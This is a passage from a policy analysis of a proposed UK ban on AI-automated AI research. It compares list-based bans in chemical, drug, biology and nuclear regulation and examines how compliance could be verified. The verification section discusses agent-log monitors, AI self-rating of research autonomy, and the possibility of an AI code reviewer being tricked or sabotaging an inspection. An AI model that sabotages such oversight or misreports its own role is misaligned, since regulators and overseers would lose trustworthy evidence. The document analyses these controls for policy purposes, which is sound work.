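| Share of research time that stays human | Speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI does the rest instantly |
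|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | No limit |
| 1% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |

Judging by these figures, which are only illustrative, a ban with loopholes could still slow research considerably if people kept a substantial share of the work. Bulk approval matters so much because the ban would slow research by less than a tenth if the supervisor's clicks took up only 1% of research time.

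The formula assumes that the human share is fixed, that people do their part at the old pace, and that the laboratory does the same mix of work as before. Gustafson's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites as a counterpoint to Amdahl's, allows the amount of work to grow. Suppose people spend a fifth of every week making decisions, and AI uses the other four-fifths to do ten times as much as before. The week then contains 0.2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 times as much work. Most of the added work is more experiments per human decision, so the laboratory would not necessarily learn 8.2 times as much.

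Substitution could weaken the ban further, because a laboratory might make up for scarce human judgment by running a huge number of automated experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a set of tasks that can partly compensate for one another. If people do a fifth of the tasks and computing power for the rest is unlimited, the paper's value for substitution gives a maximum speed-up of about 62 times, compared with 5 times if substitution is impossible. If people do half the tasks, the maximum is about 5.9 times instead of 2. No laboratory has unlimited computing power, but the range is too wide to justify basing a law on the figure of 3.6.

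A ban has less effect when other delays already slow research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that it takes a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model. If a fifth of research time went on waiting that AI could not shorten, AI would make research only 3.6 times faster even without a ban. A ban that reserved another fifth for people would reduce that to about 2.2, a much smaller drop than the fall from 10 to 3.6 without the waiting.

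Tadepalli's model also gives supporters of a ban a stronger argument than the simple formula does. He asks when AI progress could keep accelerating without extra chips or researchers. This happens in 49% of his simulations, and one condition is that the share of tasks only people can do keeps shrinking quickly enough. He does not model a ban, but if a law kept that share from falling below a fixed level, research in his model would eventually reach a ceiling and progress would stop accelerating. The UK draft requires approvals but sets no minimum share, and a company would have an incentive to make those approvals quicker each year.

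### Repairing the list

The simplest fix is to copy the test in section 5(4) into section 6, so that approval counts only if a person has meaningful control over the material steps. This would remove the argument from *Fisher v Bell* and probably make the one-click approval of 200 designs an offence. But honest laboratories would have to guess how much an approver must read. Regulations could reduce the doubt by requiring a named approver, a record of what that person read and a limit on the number of designs in one decision. Some approvals would still be careless, but prosecutors could examine the records.

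With an open list, researchers can't be sure that an unlisted task is allowed. The draft's list is already open, but that helps with few of the seven practices. A court might read the list to include a software tool made mainly for AI research. The list cannot cover human-led scaling, because no AI directs the work, or a foreign laboratory, because the territorial clause excludes it.

Ministers' power to add items is better for certainty because everybody can read a new item before it takes effect. A new item cannot cover work that a laboratory has already finished, since the Human Rights Convention forbids retrospective crimes. Ministers can add new accelerants, but section 6(4) does not let them rewrite the autonomy test. A minister who wanted to use regulations to deal with bulk approval would have to add a second accelerant with a stricter test and leave the old one in place. Ministers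 could also add very large training runs, if these met the requirement of making superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible.

A general clause would cover the most activities but leave the most uncertainty about what is illegal. Section 7 already contains one. It forbids activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" a superintelligent system, whether or not they involve a listed task. A company that announced superintelligence as its goal and then trained a much larger model could be guilty even if people did all the research. An engineer who improved a compiler might not know whether the clause applied to him, and the maximum penalty is life imprisonment.

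Parliament could reduce this problem by using the general clause to stop work rather than punish it. Section 26 already lets a minister suspend an activity if the minister reasonably believes that someone has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing the activity creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. Ignoring a suspension notice can lead to two years in prison. If unlisted work became criminal only after such a notice, the engineer would first get a warning that named the activity and explained the objection. A company could do some dangerous work before it received a notice, but a court would be more willing to enforce a vague clause if it punished people only after a warning.

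Legislators could also replace the list with a test based on the purpose of the work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a voluntary rule of this kind on 30 November. The Business Times reports that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at developing upcoming models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists speed limits against full recursive self-improvement among five principles for legislation. Amodei said that Anthropic's own wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

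The purpose test covers several practices that the UK list misses. During the 14 days, a researcher could not use the new model to write training data for its successor, whether she approved the examples one by one or in bulk. She also could not use it for code completion in that research. Nobody would need to decide who had directed the work.

It is less certain whether the rule applies to work with more than one purpose. An improved compiler might be meant for customers, for the next model or for both, and a company can choose how to describe it. Project records would often show the main purpose, but less often for general tools. The rule also does not prevent the use of older models for the research. As reported, it applies to what Anthropic does with the new model, so if Anthropic released that model within the fortnight, the rule would not stop a rival laboratory from using it to build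 a successor of its own.

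## What happened when other fields regulated by list?

Regulators in other fields have tried most of the fixes available to ControlAI. They have added items to a list, banned anything similar to a listed item, and relied on a general clause. Their record with chemical weapons, recreational drugs, dangerous biology and nuclear weapon design gives some idea of how well these fixes work.

### Chemical weapons

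The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, combines a general clause with a list. The general clause, in Article II (reproduced by the Alva Myrdal Centre), defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Such a chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The type and quantity must also fit that purpose. A waterworks can keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an army puts it in a shell.

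An annex lists the chemicals in three "schedules". Negotiators selected them for their toxicity, history in warfare and commercial usefulness, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from National Authority CWC, the Indian body that carries out the Convention. Governments must declare work with these chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can inspect the sites. It can also inspect some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. The schedules therefore determine most of what inspectors look at, but whether something is illegal depends on Article II.

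This distinction mattered in March 2018, when attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy who had worked for Britain. Soviet chemists had developed the Novichoks during the Cold War, but none of the schedules listed them. The attack still broke the Convention, because murder is not a permitted purpose. But a laboratory could make a little Novichok, supposedly to test gas masks, without the strict declarations and routine inspections that apply to Schedule 1 chemicals.

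It took 27 months to close that gap. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding the Novichoks in October 2018, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council approved the proposal in January 2019, although Russia dissociated itself from the decision (Arms Control Association). Russia changed its position after other governments accepted its own proposal to list further chemicals (Arms Control Association, *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*). On 27 November 2019 the member states adopted both proposals, the first changes ever made to the schedules (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019; OPCW, *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). The additions, which also covered a group of carbamate nerve agents, took effect on 7 June 2020 (Costanzi Research).

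The general clause did not prevent the Salisbury attack, for which Russia denies responsibility. Less than six months earlier, the OPCW had confirmed that Russia had destroyed every chemical weapon it had declared. But because of the clause, governments did not have to argue about whether the weapon was legal, so the delay in updating the list did much less harm than it would have done under a treaty that banned only named chemicals.

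ControlAI's draft similarly combines a general ban, in section 7, with a list of accelerants. Article II is easier to apply, though, because inspectors can compare the amount of poison an owner holds with the amount needed for its stated purpose. An AI agent that redesigns a reward, however, may use the same code and chips whether its owner wants a better translator or a superintelligence.

### New drugs

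The UK's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 and the US Controlled Substances Act ban drugs that appear on official schedules, by name or by chemical family. Drug sellers have a strong commercial reason to get around these lists. A chemist can alter a banned molecule slightly, keep its effect and sell the result legally until the government bans that too.

Official counts show how often this happens. Laboratories across Europe reported 48 new substances in 2011 and 101 in 2014, but only 51 in 2017. The EU's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), counted 50 more in 2025, about one a week, and was monitoring 1,050 in total. Worldwide, 755 such substances were on the market in 2024, including 118 that laboratories had identified for the first time, according to the *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) from the UN's drugs office, UNODC. By August 2026, UNODC had received reports of more than 1,500 in total (UNODC, 2026).

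Some drug laws are broader than a list of named substances. The United States bans substances that resemble a listed drug, and the UK bans almost anything that people sell for its effect on the mind.

| Law | What it covers | What the prosecution must show about the substance | Common way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (UK) | Listed drugs and chemical families | It is on the list | Sell a new molecule |
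| Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act 1986 (US) | Substances intended for human consumption that resemble a listed drug | Its structure is "substantially similar", and so is its actual, claimed or intended effect | Label it "not for human consumption", or use a different structure |
| Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 (UK) | Anything that alters a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the nervous system, unless exempt | It can have that effect | Sell it out of sight or from abroad |

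#### Banning whatever is similar

The Supreme Court interpreted the American law in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden had supplied a video shop in Charlottesville, Virginia, with powders known as "bath salts". He told the owner that they were like cocaine and crystal meth, but he labelled many of them "not for human consumption", a phrase he took from the statute. Some labels added that the product contained no listed drugs or analogues of them.

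A jury convicted McFadden on nine counts after the judge told jurors that he was guilty if he knowingly distributed a substance with effects similar to those of a controlled drug and meant people to consume it. The Supreme Court held that this instruction was incomplete because prosecutors also had to prove that McFadden knew the substance was controlled, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, such as its structure and effects. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the mistake had affected the verdict.

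McFadden had also argued that the law would be unconstitutionally vague unless prosecutors had to prove that he knew those features. The Court replied that requiring proof of knowledge makes vagueness less of a problem, because it protects people who do not realise what they are selling. Chief Justice Roberts wanted to protect them further. He pointed out that someone could know exactly which drug he had without knowing that the law controlled it. He gave the example of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, of which only hydrocodone is a controlled substance.

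Parliament could copy the American approach and ban research tasks "substantially similar" to those on ControlAI's list. Chemists can draw two molecules side by side, and expert witnesses still disagree about how similar they are. Engineers have no comparable way to decide whether improving a compiler is similar to optimising an AI system. A knowledge requirement would make such a clause fairer to engineers, but it would also give careless laboratories a reason not to ask questions.

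#### Banning everything with the same effect

The UK's 2016 Act bans producing or supplying psychoactive substances for people to consume, whether or not they resemble a banned drug. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison, but possession remains legal outside prisons. The Act exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines, as well as activities such as health care and research. One of its aims was to stop sellers from replacing each banned drug with a slightly different one.

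The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that open sales had largely stopped. Police identified 31 "head shops" (shops that sell drugs and drug equipment) that had closed and 332 retailers that had stopped selling the substances. Of 104 British websites, 68 closed or stopped selling them when the Act began, and 17 said they were moving to other EU countries. Only three of the remaining 19 were still active by August 2017.

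Use of new psychoactive substances also fell after the Act. In the year before it, 0.7% of people aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales, about 244,000 people, had taken one. The figure fell to 0.4%, about 143,000 people, in the next survey and stayed at that level a year later. Overall use of other drugs did not change significantly at the time, which makes it more likely that the Act caused the fall. The government could not be sure, because the ban applied to the whole country and left no region for comparison.

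However, new drugs kept arriving after the Act. A Home Office laboratory programme found eight new substances in the year before it and eight in the year after, though these numbers are small and come from selected samples, so they cannot show a trend. The review suggests that chemists still had reasons to invent new drugs, since penalties under the 1971 Act were heavier and other countries still regulated by list. But a Welsh testing service found less variety on sale, identifying 73 new psychoactive substances in the 12 months after the Act, compared with 128 in the 12 months before.

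Street dealers took over much of the trade, and use in prisons stayed high or rose. Deaths linked to the substances fell in England and Wales but rose considerably in Scotland. The campaign group Transform, in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), called the review an admission of "extensive failure", while the Home Office concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. The Home Office has the better case on shops and on use by the general public. Transform is right that the Act did not stop people from inventing new drugs, and this matters more for anyone hoping that a general clause would stop people from looking for gaps in a list of AI research tasks.

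The broad wording survived in court when the Court of Appeal rejected defendants' arguments that nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, was an exempt medicine or was not psychoactive. Prosecutors still have to match each seized substance to a laboratory reference sample, and a new compound may need tests to show that it affects the nervous system. Ministers also kept using the old list for more harmful drugs. They added 29 drugs in June 2017, which made possessing them illegal and increased the penalties for supplying them.

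The Act's short list of exemptions helps explain why such a broad ban was workable. By 2018 the government had not needed to amend the list, and had found no evidence that the ban was harming the exempt trades. If a law banned everything that could speed up AI research, its exemptions would have to include much of the software industry, along with chip design and a lot of university mathematics.

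#### Banning a whole family

Governments can also ban a whole chemical family, including molecules that nobody has made yet. In July 2025 China, where manufacturers produce many of these drugs, banned the nitazenes, a family of very strong synthetic opioids. Laboratories then detected more orphines, which the ban does not cover because they have a different structure (UNODC). One of them, cychlorphine, is more potent than fentanyl. EUDA says that the Chinese ban may be redirecting the market, but the ban cannot be the whole explanation, because the 18 deaths linked to orphines in Europe include some from a period that began in June 2024, a year before the ban.

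ControlAI's six groups of tasks resemble a family ban. Developers might likewise move to work outside the groups, such as scaling up old designs.

### Dangerous biology

American policy on dangerous biology began with a list of experiments, then added a list of germs and later dropped it. In 2004 a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink named seven "experiments of concern", including making a vaccine ineffective, making a disease spread more easily and helping a germ evade detection. It wanted experts to review these experiments before they began, but did not propose banning them.

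In 2012, after two laboratories had made bird flu spread between ferrets, the US government adopted a policy requiring special review of some federally funded research. The policy applied only to research that both used one of 15 listed agents, such as the Ebola virus or the anthrax bacterium, and could be expected to have one of seven listed effects. Researchers could tell at once whether their germ was on the list, but the policy covered no other germs, however dangerous. The list left out the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, as well as horsepox, a relative of smallpox. In 2018, Canadian scientists reported that they had assembled a horsepox virus from DNA fragments ordered by mail. An American team could have done the same work with federal money without coming under the policy.

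The government fixed this in stages. Guidance in 2017 added a review for work on potential pandemic pathogens, which it defined by how easily they would spread and how severe a disease they would cause, rather than by name. A 2024 policy covered many more agents and combined the two kinds of review in one system. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

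On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, directing officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. In the meantime, it called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The replacement took more than 14 months and was released on 28 July 2026, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026).

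The United States Government (2026) describes its new policy as a "shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach". The named germs have gone. But the policy still has a closed list of seven outcomes, almost the same seven as in 2012:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful
2. weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
3. making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
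4. making it more stable, transmissible or easy to disperse
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The descriptions of effects lasted 14 years, while the list of germs proved too narrow and had to be corrected repeatedly. This supports ControlAI's choice to describe functions instead of algorithms.

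Dropping the list of germs created the opposite problem. The new policy applies to any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, which includes bread mould. A student who bred a mould to survive more heat would be making it more stable, which is the fourth outcome. She would escape the ban only because it also requires that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". That condition now limits what the ban covers, as the list of germs used to, but applying it takes much more judgment.

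The policy handles that judgment in several ways. If the consequences could be serious, it bans federal funding for research that seeks or achieves one of the seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one. For less certain cases, scientists and their institutions must assess the risks, and an independent body reviews the project before the government decides whether to fund it. That body can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work is outside the policy. If an experiment unexpectedly proves dangerous, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

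This combination is more sensible than the one in ControlAI's draft. A biologist who is unsure about the rule can get a decision before she starts, and she may lose a grant if she makes a mistake. Under ControlAI's draft, an engineer has nobody to ask what counts as a "material stage", and a mistake could lead to life imprisonment.

The biology policy also has large gaps. Its ban covers only federal funding, because the government would need a new statute to stop privately funded work. It also leaves out most purely computational research, even the design of new organisms. Officials will monitor AI in biology, but the policy does not ban its use in hazardous projects, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported. Nobody can yet say how well the policy works, because agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their detailed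 rules, and the 2025 suspension remains in force until those rules and the review system are ready.

### Designing a nuclear weapon

Section T of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is the closest of these rules to a ban on named research tasks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not spell out which design activities countries must avoid. Hernandez's nuclear examples were mostly quantities, whereas Section T listed things that people do. According to Brookings, Iran promised not to design, develop, acquire or use:

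- computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices
- systems that set off explosives at many points at once and are suitable for a nuclear device, unless the Joint Commission approved them
- diagnostic systems for studying such explosions, unless the Joint Commission approved them
- neutron sources driven by explosives, or specialised materials for them

The Joint Commission consisted of representatives of the EU and the countries that made the agreement. It could approve the explosive systems and the diagnostic equipment because both have non-nuclear uses. The agreement did not let it approve simulating a nuclear device.

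Within two years, the parties were arguing about whether inspectors could verify any of this. In *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, a memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank critical of the agreement, Albright (2017) and his co-author praised the section for closing a loophole in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But they complained that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had made at most a general statement about checking it, while Iran repeatedly declared its military sites off limits. In September 2017 the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, said that its tools for Section T were limited. He explained that other parts of the agreement obliged Iran to declare activities or give inspectors access, but he saw no such commitment in this one.

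The problem was partly foreseeable. Carnegie Endowment (2015) had noted that the IAEA was not a party to the agreement and would verify it under its own legal authority, although some of its new tasks went beyond its earlier arrangements with Iran.

Supporters of the agreement thought the critics were exaggerating. *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (Blanc, 2017) pointed out that the dispute was about the agency's authority, not whether Iran had carried out its commitments. Brookings argued that inspectors could demand access wherever they found evidence of cheating, with less proof of nuclear intent than usual, and that Iran would cooperate to avoid the return of sanctions.

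This reply is reasonable for a test site with explosives and special cameras, which satellites or suppliers might reveal. It is weaker for computer simulations, because inspectors need some evidence before they can demand access, and a simulation can run in an ordinary office. Blanc's point shows only that nobody had made a specific accusation, not that the agency would have noticed a violation.

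The agreement broke down before anyone could settle the dispute. President Trump took the United States out of it in May 2018, and Iran has blocked the monitoring specific to the agreement since February 2021, according to Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. UN sanctions returned in September 2025 because of Iran's wider nuclear activities. Section T therefore provides little evidence about whether a list of forbidden tasks can stop a determined government. It does suggest that a law should state, for each forbidden task, what people must declare and where inspectors may go. Otherwise, governments that agree on the list may still spend years arguing about access.

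### Why AI research is harder to list

Most of these rules concern things that people can find and identify. A forensic chemist can match a powder to a reference sample, and the result is the same whoever made the powder. AI research has no equivalent test. If police seized a new reward program from a laboratory, it might look the same whether an engineer or an AI had designed it. To tell which, investigators would need records of who chose the method and when.

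A broad rule is also less disruptive when it covers rare equipment. Few people have an innocent use for a neutron source driven by explosives, so Section T restricted hardly any ordinary work. But millions of people write software, generate data or test programs, and the chips that train AI models have many other uses, so a similarly broad rule for AI would catch harmless work every day.

Biology has a physical step that AI research lacks. Someone who designs a virus on a computer must still obtain materials and grow it, and the American policy takes effect when a researcher proposes to do so. A regulator can therefore oversee the laboratory work and leave the computing unregulated. An AI agent can design a training method and try it on the same computers a few minutes later, so there is no separate step at which a similar rule could take effect.

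This also makes it harder to add new items in time. Listing the Novichoks took more than two years, whereas the AI agents in the automated safety study tried out training methods faster than a minister could list them. Rules would have to rely mainly on broad descriptions of research functions or on a general clause.

AI regulators have an advantage over the police who enforce drug laws, because the most advanced models come from a few companies with known offices, staff and large data centres. These companies resemble the head shops, which mostly obeyed the 2016 Act, more than the street dealers who replaced the shops. A ban would probably change how the companies work, even if many smaller groups ignored it. Some companies might move, as 17 of the drug websites said they would, but a data centre is much harder to move than a website.

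Partial success would also be worth less with AI than with drugs. The number of people using new psychoactive substances fell by about 40% after the 2016 Act. That was a considerable benefit even though the trade continued, because each person who stopped avoided some harm. If the fear behind a ban on automated AI research is correct, a single laboratory that broke the ban could create a system that nobody could control, even if every other laboratory complied.

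## Can anyone check whether a ban on named tasks is obeyed?

Investigators need records made at the time a research method was chosen to find out whether an engineer or an AI chose it. A large laboratory produces many such records in its ordinary work, but it holds nearly all of them, so an inspector needs either the laboratory's cooperation or legal powers to obtain them.

### What evidence does a banned task leave?

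| Evidence | What it can show | Who holds it | How an inspector could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code history | When a program changed and which account changed it | The laboratory | Request it, or run an automated review on site |
| Agent logs | What instructions an AI agent received and what it then did | The laboratory, or the company that supplies the model | Get access to the system that monitors the agents |
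| Approval records | What a person approved, and when | The laboratory | Require the laboratory to file them before work starts |
| Compute allocation | How much computing each project used | The laboratory and its cloud provider | Compare the two sets of records |
| Staff testimony | Whether anyone really considered the approvals | Current and former staff | Interview them, or offer a safe way to report |

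If a laboratory's model rewrites the rewards for its successor, the code history would show when each change happened, but it might not show whether the model chose the change or only typed what an engineer dictated. The model's logs would be more useful because they include its instructions. If the instruction was "cut the penalty for long answers by a tenth", an engineer made the decision, while "get the scores up" leaves the decision to the model.

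Anthropic already collects logs on a very large scale. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its busiest internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. These systems look for dangerous behaviour. An inspector looking for unapproved research would need a different test, but could run it on the same logs.

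Approval records matter most under ControlAI's UK draft, yet its sections on automated research do not require anyone to keep them. Section 19 sets a prison sentence of up to two years for hiding or falsifying information, but only information required by section 12 (computing power) or section 13 (dangerous skills). A laboratory that deleted its approval records for automated research would not commit this offence, although it might commit the general crime of perverting the course of justice.

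In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests that high-risk laboratories register their research plans with inspectors in advance. He was writing about an international ban, but registration would suit the UK draft because the draft depends on approval before each stage. A laboratory that wants to keep its plans secret could file a digital fingerprint of each approval, a short code that changes if anyone edits the document. The regulator could then detect a backdated approval without reading the plan, but would still not know whether the person who signed the approval had understood the plan.

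Staff could help inspectors check whether a ban is obeyed if they were asked about particular events, such as who read the agent's plan on Tuesday and for how long. General impressions are much less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR called these answers very weak evidence, since people gave them with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its sample size, framing and overly broad questions.

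Financial rewards might persuade more people to come forward. Scher's model for these rewards is the American financial regulator's whistleblower scheme, which pays 10% to 30% of the penalties collected. If a British court fined a company £1 billion under section 14, a reward at those rates would be £100 million to £300 million.

Inspectors would not have to read every record. If 1% of a laboratory's reward changes lacked approval, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time:

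1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Sampling is much worse at finding a single hidden project. If one change in 10,000 was unlawful, the same sample would have a 3% chance of including it. Sampling also cannot find a change that the laboratory left off the list.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

The nearest thing to a regular measure of who directs AI research is the index Anthropic published on 17 September 2026. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Three levels matter here:

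- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI finds a problem, works out what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement.

Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. The share of work rated AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3, the level at which Claude "collaborated".

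AL4 comes closest to the UK draft's "material autonomy", because an agent with only a high-level prompt usually has to choose its own methods. But the two do not match exactly. AL4 work would be lawful if a supervisor approved the agent's plan before each stage, and an engineer directing an AI closely might still let it choose one important method. The 26% is therefore a poor estimate of how much of Anthropic's research the draft would forbid. A prosecutor would also need evidence about a particular project, which a company-wide average cannot provide.

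The index's main weakness is that Claude rates Claude's work. If a researcher settled on a method over lunch, Claude might wrongly conclude from the written record that the AI had chosen it. Errors could also understate the AI's role. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Outsiders could test the ratings by scoring a random sample of the same records without seeing Claude's answers.

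The incentives would also change if AL4 work became a crime, because the company would then have good reason to describe it as AL3.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

The most thorough outside examination since then was by METR, which had access to Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw information on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR was studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving and why, so its findings do not confirm the 26%, but its conclusion that people still controlled the research is consistent with the index.

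METR used its access to compare Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other unpublished data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Neither the public nor a regulator that relied on published reports could have known this.

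But even 11 weeks inside the company left some questions open. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about it. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, but that figure depends on a guess about how fast the company would have moved without AI. An inspector enforcing a task ban would have an easier question to answer, because whether somebody approved a training method is a fact about the past.

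### Checking research under the MIRI treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would rely on intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblowers. Its inspections of medium-sized training runs would also help, because a new algorithm in the code would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. This check would be of little use under the UK draft, which allows a new algorithm if people directed the research.

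In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called checking the research ban one of the plan's weak points. His main reason for optimism was that few people can do this work. He estimated that the top AI companies have one or two thousand technical staff, and that the total is perhaps 100,000 when chip companies and others are included. Inspectors could keep track of where these people work. Tracking people is no longer enough once AI systems do most of the research, because inspectors must then find out whether anyone, anywhere, is using a capable model to work on AI problems.

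Harmless and dangerous work can also look alike. A chip's power use may reveal whether it is training a model or running a finished one, but Scher points out that most realistic definitions of forbidden research would not depend on that distinction. He also expects it to be hard to decide what counts as a forbidden improvement to training data, and to predict where a research plan will lead. A study of why a model loses information from the beginning of long documents might help a hospital search its records, or help a laboratory build a much stronger general model.

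Small experiments would also be hard to detect. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers developed about half of the technical innovations in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that would reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need to test its ideas on a bigger computer, which would be easier to find.

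Scher's paper lists 28 possible measures for checking compliance. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find secret projects, and automated review of code and AI activity the best way to monitor known laboratories. Whistleblowing schemes and interviews could start quickly, but many of the methods for checking how chips are used need years of work or at least substantial research. Someone would also have to make sure that an AI reviewing code was competent, could not be tricked, and was not sabotaging the inspection. Scher is uncertain how easy verification would be.

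### The UK register of compute users

Section 12 of ControlAI's draft would give British inspectors a starting point. Ministers could designate companies that supply or control AI computing power, giving priority to those with a significant share of the national total. Each designated company would have to record who used its chips, how much they used and, as far as it knew, for what purpose. It would also have to send ministers regular reports showing its total capacity and its largest users. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that someone was using its chips to commit an offence under the Act.

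These records could show that a small company had suddenly rented 5,000 chips, but not whether a person or an agent had designed the experiments running on them. The supplier knows only what its customer says about the work, and the customer could truthfully call it "machine learning" whether or not it was lawful. The section also seems to be written for cases where one company supplies another. A laboratory with its own data centre could be designated because it controls the chips, but it might have no outside users to put on its register.

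The register would be more useful alongside the laboratory's own records of how much computing each project used. Anthropic, for example, estimated that in one week of July it used about 6% of its AI research computing for safety work. If a laboratory's records covered much less computing than its supplier had provided, an inspector could ask what the rest was for. Failing to keep the register carries only a civil penalty, which must be proportionate to the failure.

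### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Some companies have offered to let outsiders in without a law requiring it. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the evaluators would come from several organizations and have access to systems and data comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the automation index.

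This would be a much better check on the 26% than anything outsiders can do now. In early November, Anthropic was still describing the evaluators as a commitment. Sam McCandlish said that METR's study was separate from that commitment and had begun well before it, though he thought the study showed why embedded evaluators were a good idea (ETV Bharat).

The usual comparison is with nuclear power, where the American regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every plant since 1978. Those inspectors work for the regulator, however, and a plant's owner cannot ask them to leave. Anthropic's evaluators would be there at the company's invitation, and the duties it lists for them do not include stopping a project. If Anthropic could redact their findings as it redacted METR's, they might be unable to tell the public much of what they saw.

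Khanna's bill would reportedly require federal approval, which would make some scrutiny compulsory. Inspectors could compare the description in each application with the work itself.

### How much access does each target require?

Outsiders can often see a harmful output. The victim of a forged picture can find it online, and Hugging Face discovered the July attack on its own systems. To check whether a company obeys a capability rule, a regulator needs access to the model, perhaps for a few weeks and through a remote connection. The test results have the limits described earlier, but the tester doesn't need to read staff messages or learn how the company trained the model.

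Checking a task ban requires access to the workplace itself, and for much longer, because a laboratory makes new research decisions every day. Putting two resident inspectors at each of a few leading developers, as at an American nuclear plant, would cost very little compared with a large training run, though the inspectors would need automated tools to review the logs of 30,000 agents. But no regulator could put inspectors in every small company the UK draft covers, so limiting the ban to the largest developers would also make it much easier to check.

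### Secrecy, privacy and borders

Companies can reasonably object that inspectors would learn their most valuable secrets. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. Inspectors could see everything and publish only their conclusions, but Infobae reports that the public then has to trust METR's judgment more than is ideal. Automated review that reports only suspected violations could reduce the number of people who see the secrets. Secrets are harder to protect in a criminal trial because the defence must be able to challenge the evidence, though a judge can hear sensitive parts in private.

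The privacy objection is strongest against measures aimed at people. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, secure rooms where personal phones are banned, and lie detectors, which he admits scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. He warns that governments could misuse such powers to repress political opponents or suppress legitimate research. MIRI's treaty authors reply that a superintelligence controlled by a few people would threaten freedom more, and that narrow powers, shared international control and transparency would limit abuse. The argument about superintelligence will persuade only readers who already think it is a serious prospect.

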